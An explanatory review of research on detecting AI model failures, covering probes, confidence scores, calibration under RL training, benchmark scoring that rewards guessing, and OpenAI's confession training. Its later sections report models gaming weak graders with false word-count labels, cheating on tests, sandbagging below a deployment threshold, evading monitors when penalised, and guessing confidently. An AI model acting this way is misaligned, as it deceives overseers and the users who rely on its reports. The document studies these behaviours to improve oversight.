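In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a model without new labels. They train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and raise an alarm when the share of cases with high estimated error grows. The second model doesn't need to be precise, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. On four data sets, including house prices and bicycle hire, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in error. They still flagged 40–90% of the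 large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of their flags were false.

Their limit on false alarms holds if harmless cases with high estimated error don't become more common. There is no similar limit on missed alarms, because new errors that the second model rates as small will never trigger an alarm. The experiments may also have been easier than real use. The researchers created weak spots by removing cases from the first model's training data, but the second model's data apparently still contained cases of that kind. A second model fitted before the hospital bought its new scanner would have no examples from that scanner.

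### Image classifiers under four kinds of shift

The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, called FD-Shifts, tests how well confidence scores detect errors on six image collections. Besides ordinary test images, it covers four kinds of shift:

- *sub-class shift*, where a known category appears in an unfamiliar form, such as tissue from another hospital
- *corruption*, with 15 kinds of damage such as blur, each at five strengths
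- *near new classes*, where the category is new but the setting is familiar, such as an unknown animal species
- *far new classes*, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles

Some of the scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, the entropy and the largest raw score, come straight from the network's output. Others average such scores over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Three more require special training. These are ConfidNet, a method by DeVries and Taylor that adds a confidence output, and DeepGamblers, which trains the network to withhold some probability from the categories when its prediction is uncertain. The last score, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training categories.

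The table shows some results for a small convolutional network. The figures are selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and the far new classes come from TinyImageNet, a set of general photographs.

| Score | iWildCam: ordinary | iWildCam: sub-class shift | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: corruption | CIFAR-100: far new classes |
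|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| The same, averaged with dropout | 5.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| Largest raw score | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 31.2% | 27.0% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 14.4% | 7.3% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 33.8% |

One of the two softmax scores was best or close to best in every test on ordinary images, sub-class shifts and corruptions. Methods for detecting unusual inputs, such as the largest raw score and Mahalanobis distance, did best mainly on new classes, and only on some of them. With a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest risk on new classes similar to the training classes for three image collections, but the highest for a fourth, iWildCam. When the new images were house numbers, the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 had a slightly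 lower risk with the maximum softmax probability (53.3%) than with the largest raw score (54.4%).

The softmax baseline did best in these comparisons but got much worse under shift. On CIFAR-100, its average risk quadrupled when the images were corrupted. The figures don't show how much of this came from extra errors and how much from worse ranking. Dropout could also increase risk. With a vision transformer on tissue from a new hospital, average risk was 30.4% with dropout and 6.3% without it, although dropout had been slightly better on tissue from the original hospitals.

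Jaeger and colleagues found no sign that disagreement between the dropout runs was especially useful on unfamiliar images, although theory suggests it should be. Their results therefore give little support for treating one score as a sign that an image is ambiguous and another as a sign that it is unfamiliar.

Rounding can put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, very high probabilities round to exactly 100%, which creates ties. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published methods may have beaten the baseline only because of rounding.

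*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes two scores based on margins, such as the gap between the two highest raw scores, that don't require converting raw scores to probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, gaps of 20 and 40 both convert to 100%, but the raw gaps still rank the image with a gap of 40 above the other. The paper reports that these scores were more reliable than softmax scores for various classifiers and data sets, including under moderate shift.

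Even a perfect detector of new categories doesn't catch the classifier's mistakes on images from known categories. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images belong to new categories and the classifier mislabels 90 of the other 900. After the detector removes the 100, 10% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

### Moving a probe to new questions

Probes on language models have the same problem when the questions change. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. The probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but poorly to and from the biology and mathematics sets.

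The researchers compared the probes, each a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and NQ probes but below 0.5 for most pairs. More similar probes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. "Orthogonal" may be too strong a word for some of these pairs, because two random directions in so many dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. A value of 0.3 would therefore suggest that the probes have something in common.

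Training on six datasets together didn't solve the problem of predicting failures on the seventh, and neither did a more complex design with 16 specialized networks. But when training included all seven, a single linear probe came close to the specialized ones. One probe can work across very different tasks if it is trained on labelled answers from each.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to compensate for poor transfer with conformal thresholds. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task that was absent from training:

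| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted: average | Wrong answers accepted: 80th percentile of tests | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, adapted to new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted at least 47% of wrong answers. The adapted method kept to the limit far more often, but it was so strict that it rejected three-quarters of the right answers. When a score ranks the new answers badly, a stricter threshold does not improve the ranking.

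Transfer can also fail between collections of the same kind of question. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that predict errors by Gemma 3 4B before it answers, using nine collections of medical questions and five of reading comprehension. On average, a probe trained on one medical collection had an AUROC of 0.62 on new questions from that collection and 0.56 on the other eight. For reading comprehension, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Across individual pairs of medical collections, it ranged from 0.38, which is worse than chance, to 0.81. Probes trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, performed at chance on average.

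Pooling helped more here than it did across tasks. A probe trained on eight medical collections had an AUROC of 0.63 on the ninth, about the same as the 0.64 of a probe trained on the ninth itself with about an eighth as much data. Restricting the pooled probe to a random 250 of the 2,560 activations raised its AUROC to 0.68, probably because a smaller probe learns fewer quirks of its training collections. Choosing the 250 carefully gave 0.69 at best.

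Calibration can fail even if the ranking carries over perfectly. Gemma's error rate ranged from 6% on some collections of patients' questions to 72% on one set of exam questions, so a probability calibrated on one collection would be badly wrong on another.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, got better transfer by changing what the probe predicts. They add the word "True" or "False" after the model's answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. The training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers with each word. The researchers trained these probes only on TriviaQA and compared them with ordinary probes, which predict directly whether the answer is right. They tested both on HaluEval, another set of general questions, and PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. The AUROCs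 were:

| Base model | Added word: TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA | Ordinary probe: TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new probes transferred better in five of six cases. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the balanced data, which they argue rule out shortcuts such as answer length. But balancing doesn't rule out such shortcuts for the small neural networks they used as probes. Length alone can't predict whether the added word fits, but if short answers are usually right, a probe can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. The improvement may instead come from giving the model a claim to react to, or from reading the activations at a different token. On PopQA,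 the model also often asked for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer.

Transfer also varies between base models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much more accurate a probe is than always guessing the more common outcome. On new question sets, probes on a Llama model kept 81% of this advantage, while probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the constant guess on average. A badly placed cut-off also lowers accuracy, so the Gemma and Qwen probes may still have ranked answers better than chance.

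A developer can also add features to the probe's input that have a similar meaning for any question, such as output probabilities and entropy. Ha and Vo (2025) tried this in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* with two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The added features usually improved transfer but sometimes made it worse. In some of the cases where transfer got worse, the probe had given too little weight to the four or five general features alongside its 4,096 activations.

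### Ranking whole domains

An operator may only want to know where a model will do badly, to collect labels there first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict a text classifier's errors in new domains, then ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors. They tested this on tweets from 15 US cities, which the classifier marked as offensive or not, and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories.

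Gemma 3 12B was the best error model for the tweets, where its ranking had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true one, but on the reviews the correlation was −0.015. Llama 3.1 8B was steadier, with correlations of 0.625 on the tweets and 0.392 on the reviews. The reviews were harder partly because the classifiers were about equally accurate in every category, so small mistakes in the estimates changed the order. Ranking two domains in the wrong order does little harm when accuracy is nearly equal on both, but the operator can't tell in advance whether it is.

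### Code in a new benchmark or language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared six predictors on programs by two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each was correct. The researchers predicted whether each program would pass its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. They moved the predictors between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. They also moved them between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same problems.

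Two predictors need no labelled programs. *Confidence* is the model's probability for its one-word answer, and *EigenScore* measures how much the activations vary across several programs for the same problem. The other four read activations:

- an ordinary probe
- *LAT*, which uses the differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem
- a *value probe*, which reads only a small part of the activations that controls the verdict, in the sense that copying this part from one run into another transfers the verdict
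- *counterfactual simulation*, which copies that part into 16 other runs and measures how strongly their verdicts change

For whether a program would pass, the average AUROCs before and after a change of programming language were:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder: same language | New language | gpt-oss: same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
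| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |

The ordinary probe's score fell by 0.09 for one model and 0.17 for the other, while confidence's score fell by almost nothing. In a new language, the best predictors for Qwen3-Coder still beat confidence by about 0.05, but none for gpt-oss was significantly better than confidence.

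Confidence is stable because almost nothing in it was fitted to the old data, but how well it predicts failure still depends on the task. For Qwen3-Coder, its AUROC was 0.815 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.650 on BigCodeBench. An operator who tested it on puzzles like LiveCodeBench's and then used it for practical programming like BigCodeBench's would get a much weaker warning than expected. EigenScore is not fitted to the old data either, but for Qwen3-Coder it was near chance on LiveCodeBench even before any shift.

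No predictor of the verdicts transferred reliably between the two benchmarks. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe scored 0.829 on LiveCodeBench but 0.478 when transferred to BigCodeBench. Across programming languages, the value probe was among the best predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, scoring 0.728 compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe, but it had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

### Whether recognizing difficulty is enough

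In both the image and the code experiments, confidence taken from the model's own output held up better than most trained alternatives. This resembles the result in calibration training, where a model's estimate of how settled its answer was carried over to new subjects better than its record of past accuracy did. After a change of language, the trained predictors for code worked mostly by recognizing hard problems. Their AUROC was 0.67–0.81 across all programs but only 0.58–0.64 among programs for the same problem. In the original language, a probe given only the problem predicted Qwen3-Coder's success as well as one also given the program (0.891 compared with 0.886).

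As with agents, recognizing difficulty is enough to decide what to test, but not to choose among attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, half for easy problems, where 90% pass, and half for hard ones, where 30% pass. A predictor that only separates hard problems from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.81. Testing the 500 programs for hard problems finds 350 of the 400 failures and misses the 50 on easy problems.

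The predictor also fails when a shift makes easy-looking problems hard. Suppose a new version of a software library breaks many programs, so that only 60% of those written for easy problems pass. The problems look the same as before, so the predictor still accepts the programs, and the failure rate among accepted programs rises from 10% to 40%. Testing 100 accepted programs would reveal this, because about 40 would fail instead of 10. The results could also help refit the predictor. In the trivia experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, about 160 labelled questions were enough for a robust probe.

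## What training pressure does to the warning signs

Further training changes the model itself, so a warning sign can stop working even on familiar questions, with no shift in the data. Three features of ordinary training can cause this: rewards that ignore confidence, marking that never penalizes a guess, and graders that reward an answer for looking right.

### Rewards that ignore confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked how RLVR, which rewards only correctness, changed the confidence of Qwen3 8B during training on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which left much less variation for a confidence threshold to use in separating likely errors from correct answers.

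The researchers also measured *positive calibration error*, which counts only the confidence bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Measure | Token probability: before RLVR | After | Stated confidence: before RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| ECE | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
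| Positive calibration error | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

These averages come from the five individual results, because two of the paper's printed averages don't match them. The ordinary calibration error fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Overconfidence got worse only for token probabilities. Both kinds of confidence got worse at ranking answers, and stated confidence ended up close to chance.

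Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. By the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, but the figure reported after training does. The researchers may have averaged it over only the overconfident answers. An average confidence of 0.98 at 60% accuracy would also imply an ECE of at least 0.38, so they must have measured the rise in confidence on other answers or in another way.

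In programming, by contrast, RLVR made the model better at ranking its code by how likely it was to be correct, though also more overconfident. AUROC and positive calibration error both rose on each of three sets of tasks, with AUROC going from 0.66 to 0.79 in one case.

RLVR's reward allows a model to put all its probability on a single right solution but doesn't require it. A model that divides its probability among ten right solutions gets the same reward as one that always writes the same solution. Ma and colleagues argue that RLVR makes overconfidence unavoidable because the best policy always concentrates its probability this way, but they prove only that one of the best policies does. Puri and colleagues state more cautiously that such training can put most of the probability on single outputs, which is consistent with what the reward allows.

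The problem is older than RLVR. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gives 80% to continuations that occur 60% of the time, lowering that figure toward 60% improves its score. A reward for correctness alone does not correct this overconfidence.

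### Separating the two rewards

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, the method Fan and colleagues compared with CREDO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration trains only the stated confidence. The model therefore can't raise its calibration reward by giving a worse answer, as it can when a single badly weighted reward covers both.

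DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13 across the five sets of problems, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy. When the researchers stopped separating DCPO's rewards, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.26.

DCPO's calibration reward still has a flaw. Like CREDO, it uses a target that combines the outcome of the attempt with the success rate of eight attempts. The penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and this target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts count equally, and a model gets a question right 60% of the time but can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% but only 0.20 if it states 80%, so the model earns more reward by overstating its chances.

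This may be one reason why DCPO was less well calibrated than RLCR in the mathematics tests by Fan and colleagues.

### Marking that rewards guessing

A model may guess even when its own behaviour contains a clear warning that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Comparing them would have shown that the model didn't know.

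Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades each response out of 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, which would include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors.

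They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering scores 4*p* − 3 on average. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. This is Chow's rule with *d* = 0.25. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 67%.

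Human exams often penalise wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Telling the model the penalty is new, and the AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't do this. An evaluator who states the threshold can vary it and check whether the model declines more questions as the penalty for errors rises. The paper calls this ability *behavioural calibration*, and it doesn't require the model to write a percentage.

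### Tests of the scoring argument

The version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* adds experiments. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), two small OpenAI models from 2025 answered the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first without any mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
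|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

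The figures also show that GPT-5-mini had useful information about its own errors. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions but added only 5.8 percentage points of right answers. If its results on the first group stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined. Ordinary accuracy penalizes a model for using that information to decline questions, because even poor guesses are sometimes right.

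A second experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When scoring wasn't mentioned, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When one point was deducted per wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

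Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

These results show that the usual scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful. To show that scoring also caused the models to guess, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers don't always follow the incentive to guess, since OpenAI released it even though it declined most of these questions and had lower accuracy as a result.

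Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains correctly when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary conversation. A test without stated penalties could measure whether a model recognizes that misstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than misexpanding an acronym, but evaluators would have to agree on how much worse each error is.

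The scoring rule also can't improve the information a model uses to decide whether to answer. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining helps with the birthday question but not with confident errors, because a model that estimates its chance of being right at 95% will answer even when a wrong answer loses 9 points.

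Some developers and researchers have taken up these ideas. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a net score calculated by the same rule as Artificial Analysis's, although Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty. In their study of confidence rewards, Tan and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that base training rewards on behavioural calibration. Still, several leading models had high hallucination rates in late 2026, which shows that guessing remains common.

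### Answers that only look right

Many answers, such as essays, medical summaries and contract advice, have no answer key that a program can check them against. For these, developers often train the base model to score well with a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is. The reward then depends on which qualities the reward model detects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward model that scores confident, fluent answers higher than accurate ones pushes the base model towards detailed fabrications.

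Training against a grader can remove errors or merely hide them, and the grader's own results may not show which has happened. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the grader notices 60 of the errors. The table shows two possible outcomes of further training:

| | Right | Wrong, and the grader notices | Wrong, and the grader misses it | Errors among approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
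| Before training | 900 | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| After training that corrects 50 errors | 950 | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |
| After training that disguises 50 errors | 900 | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |

The grader rejects 10 answers instead of 60 in both cases. To tell the outcomes apart, the developer needs a better check, such as an expert's review of a random sample of approved answers. Even in the good case, the grader now predicts failures less well. It catches 10 of 50 errors instead of 60 of 100, because most of the remaining errors are ones it could never detect.

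The same argument applies to any failure signal that a developer turns into a penalty. A probe, for example, is useful because certain patterns in the activations tend to accompany errors. If training penalizes the model whenever the probe flags an error, the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer errors, or by making the same errors without those patterns. Training tends to favour whichever change is easier to learn. In experiments, models have learned to evade a detector or monitor under this kind of pressure.

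Choosing between finished models can have a milder version of the same effect. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that version may make the fewest errors, or its errors may be the hardest for the detector to find.

Training a failure signal doesn't always destroy it. RLCR trains a model's stated confidence directly, but it scores that confidence against an answer key. The danger arises when training rewards the absence of a warning, or when a grader that the model can fool decides what to reward.

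### Rewarding an honest account

OpenAI has tried to train a model to report its own faults without an answer key. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, the *confession*, which the model writes on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

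A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, meaning how complete and accurate it is, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test and then reports the cheating keeps any reward from the cheating and gets a further reward for the report. Hiding the cheating would therefore do nothing to protect the first reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as disobeying instructions, exploiting faulty tests and inventing facts. The tasks differed from those used in training. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

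OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to report about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it failed to report 44%. A low figure can therefore reflect good behaviour as well as honest reporting, so anyone who wants to use confessions to predict failure needs to know both how often the model misbehaves and how often it reports doing so.

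In a second experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model that was bad at counting to grade both outputs. The task was to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, for example alternating between 12 and 18. During training, the base model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the grader often accepted the label. The model's accuracy rose according to the weak grader but fell according to a stronger one.

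The confessions became more accurate over the same period, even though the same weak grader scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures to meet the word counts. In one case, a letter from a chef trying tennis, it labelled its sentences as correct but then confessed that the first one didn't seem to have 12 words.

This is the best evidence for the method, because the two outputs faced the same faulty grader and moved in opposite directions. But greater honesty may not explain the whole rise in admissions. Early in training, the model presumably failed mostly by miscounting, while later it also deliberately used false labels. OpenAI found that the model reports deliberate faults more easily than mistakes it hasn't noticed, so a growing share of deliberate faults would raise the admission rate even if the model had become no more honest.

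### Is honesty the easiest path?

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might cheat in its answer but not in its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But a model that admits to cheating can point to the line of code where it cheated, which the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, the model earns more reward on average by admitting that it cheated than by denying it.

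The comparison depends on the grader accepting true admissions more often than false denials. That is likely for a false word count, since the words in a sentence are easy to count once it is pointed out, but less likely for a subtle fault. Suppose the grader almost never notices a flaw in a long statistical analysis, so it accepts 97% of denials, but it accepts only 90% of admissions because it doesn't always follow the explanation of the flaw. Denial then earns more reward. Honesty may therefore be hardest to train for the faults that are hardest to see, which are also the ones that remain after training against a weak grader.

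A model can't always predict which faults a grader will miss, so it has some incentive to report a fault even when the grader might miss it. A developer can strengthen this incentive by giving the grader more computing time or better tools than the base model had. But training will still reward the model for denying faults that the stronger grader is unlikely enough to catch.

The results give little sign that the model reported imaginary faults, which a grader that accepts admissions too readily might encourage. When the model had met the word counts, its confessions were mostly accurate and more reliable than the grader's verdicts on the main answers.

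Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference, because the untrained model usually denied the fault correctly or didn't mention it. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said that the behaviour broke a particular instruction, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether the behaviour had happened. This makes confessions more useful, but the change could come from checking the answer more thoroughly as well as from greater honesty.

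Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). The prompt mentioned that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. They also fit the idea that admissions are harder to obtain when there is little concrete evidence, because a grader can check a wrong answer much more easily than a motive.

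The ML Safety Newsletter, published by the research organization Center for AI Safety, warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours models that conceal their faults as well as models that have none. Penalizing a probe's alarms creates the same problem. Developers can still use confessions to make safer changes. For example, if confessions reveal that a model has been writing false word counts, the developer can add a program that counts the words and reward the main answer for its real length.

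### Known faults and unrecognized errors

Nearly all the missing admissions that OpenAI examined occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it limits how well confessions can predict failure. Most errors on factual questions, medical scans and programming tasks are unintentional mistakes rather than broken rules that the model has noticed.

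In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model endorsed 100 of its 350 wrong answers and rejected 50 right ones. A perfectly honest confession would therefore report 300 faults, of which 250 are real, and catch 71% of the errors. Rewarding honesty could not raise that figure unless the model also got better at checking its work.

Confession training may also improve the model's checking, since the grader rewards a complete and accurate assessment. A model that has to go through its instructions one by one may find a requirement it overlooked while writing. This is more likely to work for a word limit or a forgotten instruction than for a false belief about a date, because the model can compare its text with the instructions but has nothing to check the belief against.

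The fixed format also limits what a confession contains. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly about everything it is asked and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its written reasoning can reveal such problems because it doesn't follow a list. The researchers had another model try to detect particular behaviours from the base model's reasoning, its confession or both. In many cases the confession was less useful than the reasoning, though in some it improved detection. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which a report on broken instructions isn't designed to cover.
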